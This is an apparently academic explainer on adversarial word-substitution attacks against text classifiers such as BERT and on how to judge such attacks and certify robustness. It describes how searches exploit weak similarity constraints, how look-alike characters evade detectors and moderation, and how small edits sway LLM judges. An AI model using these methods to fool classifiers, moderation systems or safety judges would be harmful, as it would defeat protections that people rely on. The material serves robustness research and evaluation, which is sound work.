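Roth and colleagues point out that an embedding space has only one position for each word, however many meanings the word has, so replacements with the wrong sense get through. Thesauruses cause the same problem if an attack ignores the sense. Chiang and Lee give the example "I highly recommend it", where "commend" would keep the meaning, but WordNet also lists "urge", which belongs to a different sense of "recommend". Of the 26,600 replacements they examined from PWWS attacks on a BERT news classifier, 20.2% were synonyms in the right sense and 75.4% were synonyms in another sense. These figures may exaggerate the problem, because software chose the sense of each original word and a synonym listed under another sense can still fit.

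Some substitutions with opposite meanings also pass the constraints. In a film review that Morris and colleagues print, TextFooler changed "beautifully articulated portrayals" to "terribly jointed portrayals". In another, about a film that dares viewers to say why a romance is "impossible", it changed that word to "conceivable".

### Similarity between whole texts

A sentence encoder turns a whole text into a list of numbers, and the constraint compares the lists for the original and altered texts by cosine similarity. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) tested this kind of constraint by replacing words with antonyms while keeping the similarity high. In one test, the Universal Sentence Encoder, which TextFooler also uses, gave "Two men are sitting down" and "Two women are standing down" a similarity of 0.93.

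The attacked model had to judge whether the sentence followed from "Two bearded men sit side by side". Once the sentence was altered, the model correctly changed its answer from "follows" to "contradicts". In an ordinary attack, this would have counted as a success, although only the encoder was wrong. Morris calls such texts second-order adversarial examples. In a film review, replacing "please", "love" and "young" with "displease", "hate" and "old" still gave a similarity of 0.92 to the original, compared with 0.96 for a version with two near-synonyms.

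Chiang and Lee found the same weakness on average. When they replaced up to ten words in news articles, antonyms lowered the similarity about as much as synonyms did. Even random common words left it at roughly 0.80 or more, while many attacks set their minimum at 0.85 or lower. Two texts that share most of their words get similar lists of numbers, whatever the remaining words mean. The problem is worse in longer texts, where each replacement is a smaller part of the whole. Some attacks therefore compare only the 15 words around each change.

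In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) measured how much TextFooler gains by comparing each new version of a text with the previous version instead of the original. Against BERT on news articles, TextFooler succeeded on 88.8% of texts with no sentence-similarity check, and its own check lowered this only to 85.0%. Comparing with the original text instead, at the same minimum similarity, lowered it to 25.0%.

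### Grammar and fluency

A part-of-speech constraint rules out some synonyms in the wrong sense, but it doesn't prevent a change in meaning when both words are the same part of speech. One of TextFooler's successful attacks replaced one adverb with another, so that a film described as "hardly memorable" became "just memorable".

Singh and colleagues show two attacks on a news classifier, one that replaced "Wednesday" with "Thursday" and another that replaced "Congress" with "Senate". Both replacements are nouns that fit the sentence, but they change the meaning of the report. The article's topic stays the same, so these could still be valid adversarial examples for a topic classifier, though not for a model that checks facts.

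Matching parts of speech does not ensure correct grammar either, since "know" and "knew" are both verbs. In 50% of the TextFooler examples that Morris and colleagues checked, LanguageTool, an open-source grammar checker, found more errors in the changed text than in the original. The changed texts included phrases that people rarely write, such as "we wanting" and "can't compares". Adding a grammar checker as a constraint removes the errors it detects, but it misses many. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 correct news texts and put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into the wrong form, but LanguageTool reported an average of only 0.97 errors per text.

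A fluency constraint uses a language model to estimate how probable the new word is in its context. Morris's version rejected a replacement if its log-probability under GPT-2 was at least 2 lower than the original word's. With natural logarithms, the new word had to be more than about a seventh as probable as the old one. This rejects words that are unlikely in that position, such as "gargantuan" before "character interaction". "Women" and "standing" passed because the new sentence is as ordinary as the old one.

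Attacks that take their substitutes from a language model can also change the meaning of a text. In *Breaking the Reviewer*, BERT-ATTACK changed "implicit relation discovery" to "explicit relation discovery" in a scientific text, which reversed the meaning but still read well. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that replacements guided by a language model were much more readable than those guided by gradients and still fooled the models. This improved readability is not evidence that the replacements preserved the meaning.

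### Limits on the amount of change

A cap on changed words prevents an attack from rewriting the whole text, but changing one word can be enough to reverse a review's meaning. The change from "hardly memorable" to "just memorable" replaced only one word, so any cap that allows changes would permit it.

Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements, usually of characters, that turn one text into another. It suits misspellings, where a small distance often means that readers can still recognize the word. It is a poor measure of whether replacing a whole word preserves the meaning. "Implicit" and "explicit" differ by only two letters but have opposite meanings, while "film" and "movie" mean the same thing but share few letters.

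### Why a search finds the gaps

A constraint that is usually right can still produce mostly invalid adversarial examples, because a search doesn't choose at random among the candidates that pass. Suppose that a 20-word text has ten permitted substitutes per word and that 1% of permitted substitutes reverse the meaning. If these are spread at random, the probability that the text has at least one is

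$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 0.87$$

A random choice among the 200 changes would pick a reversal 1% of the time. Full greedy search compares all 200 and keeps the one that raises the score most. With a good classifier, that change is likely to be a reversal, because the classifier's confidence in "positive" should fall when the review becomes less positive. The more accurately the classifier's scores reflect the meaning of the text, the more strongly they steer the search towards changes in meaning.

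Odd words have a similar advantage because a model has seen them less often. Hauser and colleagues found that the median word TextFooler removed from Yelp reviews appeared 4,240 times in the training data, while the median word it inserted appeared 19 times. They retrained BERT on texts with random permitted substitutes, which lowered TextFooler's success rate on Yelp from 90.5% to 29.8%. This suggests that many of the original errors came from unfamiliar wording. Some were still genuine errors, since a rare word can be a correct synonym.

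The quality of the text also falls as the search continues. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization*, tracked a greedy search on four IMDB reviews. As the score against BERT rose, the number of changed words grew rapidly and the similarity to the original fell. They propose a search that also optimizes for few changes and high similarity, instead of treating these only as limits. This makes the search less likely to change the text as much as the constraints allow, though it still relies on an encoder to measure similarity.

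### TextFooler with stricter constraints

Jin and colleagues presented TextFooler as an attack that preserves a text's meaning, its grammar and the label people would give it. Morris and colleagues tested this in 2020. They used TextFooler to attack BERT classifiers of IMDB, Yelp and short film reviews, and took 100 successful examples from each dataset. Ten crowd workers per example saw the original and the changed text side by side, with the differences highlighted. The workers rated how much they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree").

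TextFooler's average rating was 3.28, close to "not sure", while Morris and colleagues had set the standard at 4, "agree". In a separate test, workers saw one film review at a time and judged whether a computer had altered it. They were right 69.2% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

Morris and colleagues then used human ratings to choose new thresholds. They set the minimum word similarity at 0.9 after asking workers about pairs of words. After asking about whole texts, they set the minimum sentence similarity, measured with a BERT-based encoder, at 0.98. They also added a grammar checker, LanguageTool. The new attack, TFAdjusted, kept the same search method.

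| Texts | Meaning rating, TextFooler | Meaning rating, TFAdjusted | Success, TextFooler | Success, TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Short film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI sentence pairs | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI sentence pairs | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The attack success rate fell from over 80% to under 20% on every dataset. Workers also found the new examples harder to spot, guessing correctly 58.8% of the time. For example, in a review praising a film's "clever bits", TextFooler changed the phrase to "clever smithereens" and TFAdjusted changed it to "clever traits", and both versions fooled BERT.

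Removing the word-similarity threshold had the largest effect, raising the attack success rate on Yelp from 5.3% to 74.6%. Removing the sentence-similarity threshold raised it to 22.9%, and removing the grammar check raised it to only 5.8%.

The search method mattered far less than the constraints, as in Yoo and colleagues' benchmark. In another comparison on short film reviews, Morris and colleagues replaced TextFooler's greedy search with a genetic algorithm. This raised the success rate from 91.1% to 95.0% under the loose constraints and from 10.6% to 12.0% under the strict ones, but used at least 40 times as many queries. Published success rates therefore depend heavily on the constraint thresholds. Even with identical checks, any example the checks wrongly accept is counted as an error by the attacked model.

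Higher-quality examples did not improve adversarial training. TextFooler produced 7,382 examples from 9,595 training reviews, and TFAdjusted produced 825. Morris and colleagues trained five BERT models with each set and found no significant gain in robustness from either. Because results varied considerably between training runs, Morris and colleagues suggest that the improvement Jin and colleagues reported may have come from a single favourable run.

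### How readers judge the results

Estimates of TextFooler's quality range from very good to almost worthless, largely because researchers asked different questions.

| Study | What people judged | Result for TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | The label of each version | Labels matched for 92% of examples |
| *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* | Whether a text is positive or negative | 85.9% correct, compared with 88.8% for unaltered texts |
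| Morris and colleagues | Whether all the changes preserve the meaning | 3.28 out of 5 |
| Hauser and colleagues | Whether one replacement preserves the meaning | 24% of replacements scored above 5 out of 7 |

Hauser and colleagues went on to estimate how many whole examples were valid. They required every replacement in an example to score above 5, which meant "somewhat agree". If $q$ is the share of replacements that do, and $p(i)$ is the share of examples with $i$ replacements, then the expected share of valid examples is

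$$\sum_i p(i)\, q^i$$

If each replacement independently has a $q = 0.24$ chance of being valid, an example with three replacements has a 1.4% chance. The share of valid examples came to about 4% for TextFooler. It was lower for the other three attacks, down to about 1% for BAE, which requires a sentence similarity of at least 0.936.

The formula treats replacements as independent, but how validity is defined matters more. A review can lose a shade of meaning with every changed word and still be clearly negative, in which case a model that classifies it as positive is wrong. The 4% is therefore a reasonable estimate of how often TextFooler produces a faithful paraphrase, but it is far too low for how often TextFooler exposes a real error in sentiment classification. The first two rows of the table come closer to measuring how often it exposes such errors.

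The wording of the question also affects people's answers. Morris and colleagues warn that people tend to call two texts "similar" when they share most of their words, even if the meanings differ. In a first trial by Hauser and colleagues, many crowd workers misunderstood the task and agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserved the meaning, apparently because both words fit the same sentence. The researchers then added an explanation and rejected workers who failed test items like this one.

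The largest of these studies is *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, by Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy. They showed 378 people reviews of up to 50 words, some original and some altered by one of nine attacks on DistilBERT. Participants labelled each text and said whether they thought a computer had altered it. The table shows eight of the attacks and the source of each one's substitutes.

| Attack | Source of substitutes | Correct label from readers | Suspected of alteration |
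|---|---|---|---|
| None (original text) | – | 88.8% | 21.4% |
| IGA | Embedding space | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| TextFooler | Embedding space | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| FGA | Embedding space | 84.2% | 46.5% |
| PWWS | WordNet | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| BERT-ATTACK | Language model | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| Particle swarm | HowNet | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| BAE | Language model | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| CLARE | Language model | 55.4% | 55.9% |

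Across all nine attacks, readers gave 28.1% of the altered texts a different label from the original. They also disagreed with the official label on 11.2% of the unaltered texts, so the attacks account for roughly 17 percentage points of the disagreement on altered texts. Readers suspected that 60.3% of the altered texts had been changed.

The three embedding-space attacks mostly kept the label, but their texts often sounded unnatural. Readers found texts from BAE and CLARE less suspicious than those from most other attacks, but labelled them hardly better than by guessing. Fluent substitutes can therefore mislead more than awkward ones, because a researcher who skims the results sees nothing wrong with the text. FGA, which combines embedding distance with a language-model filter and a 20% cap on changed words, did fairly well on both measures.

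Dyrmishi and colleagues found that changing more words made readers more suspicious but had no measurable effect on whether they chose the correct label. A cap on changed words therefore helps more to hide an attack than to preserve the label. Suspicion may differ for an attack's usual output, because the study deliberately included equal numbers of lightly and heavily altered texts.

Work since then has mostly focused on fooling models, and *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (2026) still describes research on how people perceive adversarial text as limited. In one of the newer human evaluations, reported in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, judges classed 63% of the texts as changed in meaning and 30% as nonsensical. The study suggests that substitutes proposed by a language model caused most of the changes in meaning and that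 deletions caused much of the nonsense. The sample came from a single dataset and mostly from attacks on an adversarially trained model, which may have forced the search into more drastic edits.

### Language models as judges

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly ask a large language model whether a changed text keeps its meaning or label. Such a model can use context to interpret word sense and negation, which the older encoders handle badly. *Turning Bias into Bugs* (2026), a study of stylistic edits that raise the scores given by judge models, used GPT-5 to rate how well each edit kept the meaning, on a scale from −1 to 1. Edits that changed the sentiment averaged 0.887 and edits that added authority averaged 0.717, both lower than purely structural changes. The ratings distinguish between types of edit, but only human ratings of the same texts could show whether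 0.717 is good enough.

Judge models also make mistakes on unaltered text, as GPT-4o did with some film reviews in the tests of LBA. Small changes to the text can also influence them. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) shows a minimal edit raising a judge's score from 9.3 to 10.0. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a review of attacks on such judges, describes emojis that shift a safety judge's verdict and superficial phrases that earn a high score without any real reasoning.

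These weaknesses matter most if the judge is one of the constraints during the search. The search then tests many candidates against the judge and keeps those that pass, including those that pass by mistake, as it does with a sentence encoder. Using the judge only on the finished examples is safer, because the search cannot select for its errors. The judge may still make the same errors as the attacked model, especially if both are language models trained on similar data. A researcher can estimate the judge's reliability by mixing in unaltered texts and obvious reversals, as Hauser and colleagues did with their crowd workers, and by having people label a sample.

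### Misspellings and look-alike characters

Some attacks keep the same words but change how they are spelled. They may imitate typing errors, use common misspellings such as "acheive", replace letters with similar-looking characters, or break up words with spaces or other marks. Readers usually still recognize the intended word, but the model may not, because the altered word is missing from its vocabulary or splits into unfamiliar fragments. The text keeps its meaning as long as readers can work out the original words, so these attacks avoid the problem of antonyms and wrong senses.

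Most character-based changes are conspicuous. Roth and colleagues write that look-alike characters tend to be either almost invisible or very obvious, depending on the font and the character. Dyrmishi and colleagues left character-based attacks out of their study because people notice them easily and spelling and grammar checkers can reverse them. Liu and colleagues note that such attacks often succeed but are easy to defend against.

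The main defence is to clean the text before it reaches the model. A spelling checker can restore misspelled words, and a conversion table can replace look-alike characters with ordinary letters. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) reports that look-alike characters evaded a detector of machine-written text in 41% of samples before this conversion and 2% after it. The study's greedy word-replacement attack found no worthwhile change in 49 of 50 samples, so the detector's weakness lay almost entirely in how it handled characters.

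Cleaning can also introduce errors. A spelling checker can wrongly change names, slang and technical terms, and a conversion table can damage text that mixes alphabets for good reasons.

Whether disguised text counts as a failure of the search depends on what the test is for. If researchers want to know whether a sentiment classifier recognizes synonyms, a misspelled "superb" doesn't help them. A search that permits misspellings may use them whenever they are the easiest way to raise the score, and so never test synonyms. Researchers can prevent this by forbidding changes to characters, or by correcting the spelling in each result and keeping only those that still fool the model.

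Disguised spelling is a realistic input for a spam filter or moderation system, because people trying to evade these systems can use it and their readers may not mind. Morris and colleagues give the example of someone who distributes illegal copies of documents. The recipients know the file has been altered and care only that they can read it. A phishing email, however, has to convince its reader, and strange characters may give it away. Ordinary typing errors are worth testing in almost any system that accepts text from the public. In all these cases, the test should cover the whole system, including any step that cleans the text, because an example that works only on the bare model does not threaten users.

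### Loose and strict constraints

Hauser and colleagues corrected TextFooler's sentence check and then varied its thresholds. The table shows its success rates against BERT.

| Minimum word similarity | Minimum sentence similarity | News articles | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | 88.8% | 91.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 25.0% | 49.2% |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 22.5% | 42.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | 11.6% | 25.2% |
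| 0.8 | 0.90 | 7.5% | 11.1% |

The model and the search are the same in every row, yet the model appears either very fragile or quite robust depending on the constraints. Hauser and colleagues conclude from such results that BERT is much more robust than papers on attacks suggest. The highest success rates do exaggerate its fragility because they include many invalid texts, but the lowest rates leave out valid ones. Hauser and colleagues criticize the 0.9 and 0.98 thresholds of Morris and colleagues for excluding valid texts. These thresholds mark the point where people agree on average that the meaning survives, but people also accepted a number of replacements below it. Berger and colleagues also object that such thresholds leave most words with no substitute.

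Strict thresholds also change which errors a search can find. Chiang and Lee observed that TFAdjusted often only changed the form of a verb, because other forms of a word score higher than its synonyms and LanguageTool misses many of the resulting mistakes. They count these examples as invalid because the grammar is wrong. A reader would still give most of them the original label, so the model's error is real. But it shows a weakness with word endings and is little evidence of how the model handles synonyms.

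No threshold avoids both problems, because valid and invalid replacements overlap on every automatic measure. Having people check the results of a loose search gives a better estimate of how many texts have a valid adversarial example. Suppose a loose search succeeds on 90 of 100 texts and readers reject 60 of the results, while a strict search succeeds on 10 texts, all with valid results. At least 30 texts then have a valid adversarial example, three times as many as the strict search found. The true number may be higher because searches normally stop at the first wrong label, and continuing might have produced valid examples for some of the 60 texts whose results were rejected.

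## What a failed search says about a model

A search can fail to find an adversarial example for a text for four reasons:

- The search space contains no adversarial example.
- The space contains one, but the search took a path that missed it, as greedy search does when two changes work only together.
- The search ran out of queries before it reached one.
- Valid adversarial examples exist, but the transformation doesn't produce them or the constraints exclude them.

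The software reports the same result in all four cases, but the model is robust only in the first, and only to the changes that the search space allows.

Testers can check the other explanations by raising the query budget, trying a different search method or loosening the constraints. They can also restart a search that makes random choices. If an adversarial example exists and each run has a 20% chance of finding it, ten independent runs will all miss it about 11% of the time. Restarting a greedy search with a fixed word order only repeats the same steps. More failures make robustness more likely, but only an exhaustive search or a mathematical proof can establish it.

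Xu and colleagues give an example of failures caused by the search space. TextFooler failed on 27.6% of the film reviews in their test. Their own attack, SP-Attack, takes 50 words that often change the classifier's answer and tries them in every position, changing one word at a time. It failed on only 6.5% of the reviews, so TextFooler failed on at least a fifth of the reviews even though a single-word change could change the classifier's answer. Some of those changes may have altered the review's meaning, because SP-Attack isn't limited to synonyms.

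### Upper and lower bounds

A model's robust accuracy, or worst-case accuracy, counts only the texts that it labels correctly throughout the search space. An incomplete search can only overestimate this accuracy, because it counts a text as robust whenever it finds no error. A certificate is a proof that no text in the space changes the model's answer, so counting only correctly classified texts with certificates can only underestimate it. For the same model and search space,

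$$\text{certified accuracy} \le \text{worst-case accuracy} \le \text{accuracy under attack}$$

Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 texts correctly. A search flips the model's prediction on 50 of these, and a certification method then certifies 15 of the remaining 40.

| Result | Texts | Correct throughout the search space? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before any change | 10 | No |
| Flipped by the search | 50 | No |
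| Certified | 15 | Yes |
| Neither flipped nor certified | 25 | Unknown |

The worst-case accuracy is between 15% and 40%. A tester who reports 40% as the model's robustness assumes that all 25 undecided texts are robust. If a second search finds adversarial examples for five of them, the upper bound falls to 35%. A better certification method could raise the lower bound.

These bounds count every text in the search space, valid or not. If readers reject the altered versions of 20 of the 50 flipped texts as invalid, only 30 texts have a confirmed adversarial example. Accuracy over valid texts alone could then be as high as 60%. The lower bound is still 15%, because a certificate for the whole space also covers the valid texts in it.

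### Interval bounds

The median IMDB review has $10^{31}$ permitted variants, so a certificate has to cover them all without checking each one. Jia and colleagues do this with interval bound propagation, which calculates with ranges of numbers instead of processing each text separately.

For each position in the text, the method takes the vectors (lists of numbers) that represent the original word and its permitted substitutes, and finds the lowest and highest value of each number. These ranges form a box that contains all the permitted vectors. The method then works through the network layer by layer, calculating how low and how high each result could be. For a weighted sum $a \cdot z + b$, where the inputs $z$ lie between $\ell$ and $u$, the result lies between $\mu - r$ and $\mu + r$:

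$$\mu = \tfrac{1}{2}\, a \cdot (\ell + u) + b, \qquad r = \tfrac{1}{2}\, |a| \cdot (u - \ell)$$

If the final range lies entirely on the correct side of the decision threshold, no permitted text can change the model's answer. For a 20-word text with ten substitutes per word, computing the boxes takes only 220 word vectors, but the certificate covers all $6.7 \times 10^{20}$ variants. The calculation requires access to the model's weights.

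The method can fail to certify a robust text because the ranges are too wide. Suppose a word has the vector (2, 2) and its two substitutes have (3, 1) and (1, 3). The model adds the two numbers and answers "positive" if the total is above 3. All three words total 4, so the answer never changes. But the box runs from 1 to 3 in both directions, so the method allows for totals from 2 to 6 and cannot certify the text, even though there is no word at the corner (1, 1), where the total is 2.

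This looseness can grow from layer to layer, so Jia and colleagues trained their networks to keep the ranges narrow. They minimized a mixture of the ordinary loss and the highest loss the ranges allowed, and adjusted the word vectors so that the boxes fitted them more closely. The table shows results for a convolutional network on 1,000 IMDB reviews.

| Training | Accuracy under a genetic attack | Certified accuracy |
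|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| With randomly changed reviews added | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| With interval bounds | 75.0% | 74.2% |

Only 0.8% of the reviews are undecided for the network trained with interval bounds. The worst-case accuracy of the network trained on randomly changed reviews could be anywhere from 0.3% to 35.2%, and those two figures alone don't show whether the attack missed many errors or the ranges were too wide.

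The guarantee reduced accuracy on unchanged reviews from 89% to 81%, and each pass through the training data took two to four times as long. But once the network was trained, certifying 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the genetic attack took over three hours.

### Randomized smoothing

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) certifies models using only queries. It builds a new classifier around the original model. The new classifier makes many copies of a text, replaces the words in each copy at random, uses the original model to label every copy, and returns the most common label. This technique is called randomized smoothing, and the certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier.

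Each word has a pool of related words from which the random replacements come. A word and its synonym have similar pools, so random copies of the original text and of an altered text come largely from the same set. The votes for the two texts therefore cannot differ much, whatever the model does. Let $q_i$ be the smallest share of word $i$'s pool that also belongs to the pool of one of its permitted substitutes. Changing the text can then raise or lower any label's share of the vote by at most

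$$D = 1 - \prod_i q_i$$

where the product covers the words that the attacker may change. If the attacker may change only some of the words, it covers those with the smallest overlaps. The method certifies the text if the correct label leads the next one by more than $2D$.

Suppose the model labels 80% of the copies "positive" and 20% "negative", a lead of 60 percentage points, and the pools overlap by 90%. If the attacker may change three words, $D$ is $1 - 0.9^3 = 0.271$, and the lead exceeds the required 54.2 points. With four words, the requirement rises to 68.8 points, so the method cannot certify the text.

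SAFER estimates the votes from 5,000 copies per text. It subtracts a margin for sampling error, 4.6 points with two labels, to keep the risk of a false certificate at 1% or less. In the example, the three-word certificate barely holds after this subtraction. Certifying one text would cost 50 cents at \$0.0001 per query and \$40 at \$0.008.

The size of the pools affects both accuracy and robustness, as Ye and colleagues' results for a convolutional network on IMDB show.

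| Largest pool size | Accuracy on unchanged reviews | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 words | 88.5% | 65.6% |
| 100 words | 88.1% | 81.2% |
| 250 words | 84.8% | 80.0% |
| 1,000 words | 67.5% | 65.1% |

Larger pools overlap more, which brings certified accuracy closer to ordinary accuracy. But they also contain words that are less closely related, so the copies become harder to classify. With pools of up to 100 words, smoothing did slightly better than interval bounds, which reached 79.7% with the same synonym lists.

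A smoothed BERT had a certified accuracy of 87.35% on IMDB. Plain BERT classified 91% of unchanged reviews correctly, so smoothing lowered accuracy on those reviews by at most about four points. TextFooler reduced plain BERT's accuracy to 20.1%. The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, which needs many queries for every answer, so a company that sends each text to plain BERT once gets no protection from it.

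Certification was much less successful on Amazon reviews, which have five possible labels. SAFER certified 24.9% of them, and interval bounds certified 14.0%. These figures could come from fragile models, loose bounds or both.

### Changes that a certificate leaves out

The certificates from Jia and colleagues and from SAFER hold even if every word changes at once, but only if each replacement is a synonym on a fixed list. They don't cover typing errors, inserted words or synonyms missing from the list.

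Other certificates allow any replacement but limit the number of changed words. One way to obtain them is to hide most of the words in each random copy, because a changed word can affect only the copies in which it is visible. If each copy shows two words of a 20-word text, one changed word is visible in 10% of the copies. With five changed words, at least one is visible in 45% of the copies, so a unanimous vote would keep its majority. With six, the share is 52%, so the majority is no longer guaranteed. The drawback is that the model must classify the text from two words at a time.

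*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) deletes words instead of masking them, so its certificates also cover insertions and deletions. It deletes a larger share of the words in longer texts, which can usually lose more and still be classified. In tests with RoBERTa, this raised the average number of certified word edits on Yelp reviews from 0.75 with a fixed deletion rate to 0.99. Accuracy on unchanged reviews was 57.0%, compared with 69.3% without smoothing.

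Certifying a model against character edits can take much less computation. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) limits how much a single edit can change the output of a convolutional classifier. One run of the model then shows how many edits can be made without changing its answer. On news articles, the verified accuracy was 38.8% for one edit and 13.9% for two.

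Certificates that allow any replacement also cover changes that reverse the meaning. If a model labels "this was a good movie" as positive and is certified against any one-word change, it must also label "this was a bad movie" as positive. Certification against more changes can therefore mean that the model's label doesn't depend on words that should affect it. Restricting replacements to lists of synonyms reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

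### Certificates for larger language models

Smoothing needs no access to weights, so researchers can try it on commercial models. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) applied it to GPT-3.5 with 1,000 altered copies per text, and certified an average of 1.58 word changes for SST-2 film reviews, 3.51 for news articles and 1.16 for school mathematics problems.

These numbers apply to a shortened version of the text, because CluCERT first has a language model cut the text to its most important words. A change to the full text could affect which words remain, and the certificate doesn't cover that. The formula also includes a factor between 0 and 1 for how stable the model's answers are when a changed word is visible. A value below 1 allows more word changes, but the guarantee then depends on that value being accurate.

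Certification can also cover models that take other data along with text. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) combines a limit on the number of changed tokens with a limit on changes to a second, continuous input. For common ways of randomizing text, the worst case depends only on how many tokens may change, so the method need not list the altered texts.

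*CertMoE* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether attacks could break such certificates for three mixture-of-experts models with 14 to 42 billion parameters. These models contain many smaller networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. The study certified SST-2 reviews with two existing smoothing methods, then ran TextFooler, TextBugger and DeepWordBug within the certified limits. The attacks broke 33% to 39% of the certificates, although the methods were set to allow a failure rate of at most 10%.

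Wang and colleagues think these failures happen because changing a word can send tokens to different experts. Their method, CertMoE, also checks that the choice of experts stays within a fixed group. Adding CertMoE to one of the existing methods reduced the number of certificates for the largest model, Phi-3.5-MoE, from 94 to 38 per 100 reviews. The attacks broke none of those 38, but certification took about twice as long.

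However, the choice of experts is unlikely to be the main cause, because smoothing treats the model as an unknown rule that assigns a label to each text, and the choice of experts is part of that rule. A more likely cause is that the tests masked only 20% of the words, which left any changed word visible in about 80% of the copies. A model that relied on that word alone could change its answer in all of those copies, so even a unanimous vote doesn't guarantee that the answer will hold. The certificates, like CertMoE's, instead depended on a sampled estimate of how the model behaves when changed words are visible. The search found no broken certificates for Phi-3.5-MoE, but it was incomplete, so it doesn't prove that the 38 certificates are valid.

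### What a robustness report should include

Readers can interpret a failed search only if they know what it covered. A report should describe the search space in enough detail for someone else to rebuild it. It should give the source of the substitutes, every similarity threshold, any limit on changed words, and whether the constraints compare each new text with the original or with the previous version.

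The report should also name the search method, the kind of access, the query budget per text and the number of restarts. If testers use several searches or restarts, a text should count as surviving only if all of them fail. For certificates, the report should state which changes they cover, the permitted risk of error, and whether they apply to the original model or a smoothed version.

Finally, the report should explain how the testers checked validity and how many results passed. For the 100 texts in the earlier example, the testers could report that they allowed up to ten listed synonyms per word and changes to any number of words. They ran ranked greedy search once and a genetic algorithm five times, with at most 1,000 queries per run. Accuracy fell from 90% to 40%, certificates covered 15 texts, and 25 remained undecided. Readers accepted the changed versions of 30 of the 50 flipped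 texts, so accuracy over valid texts in this search space was between 15% and 60%.
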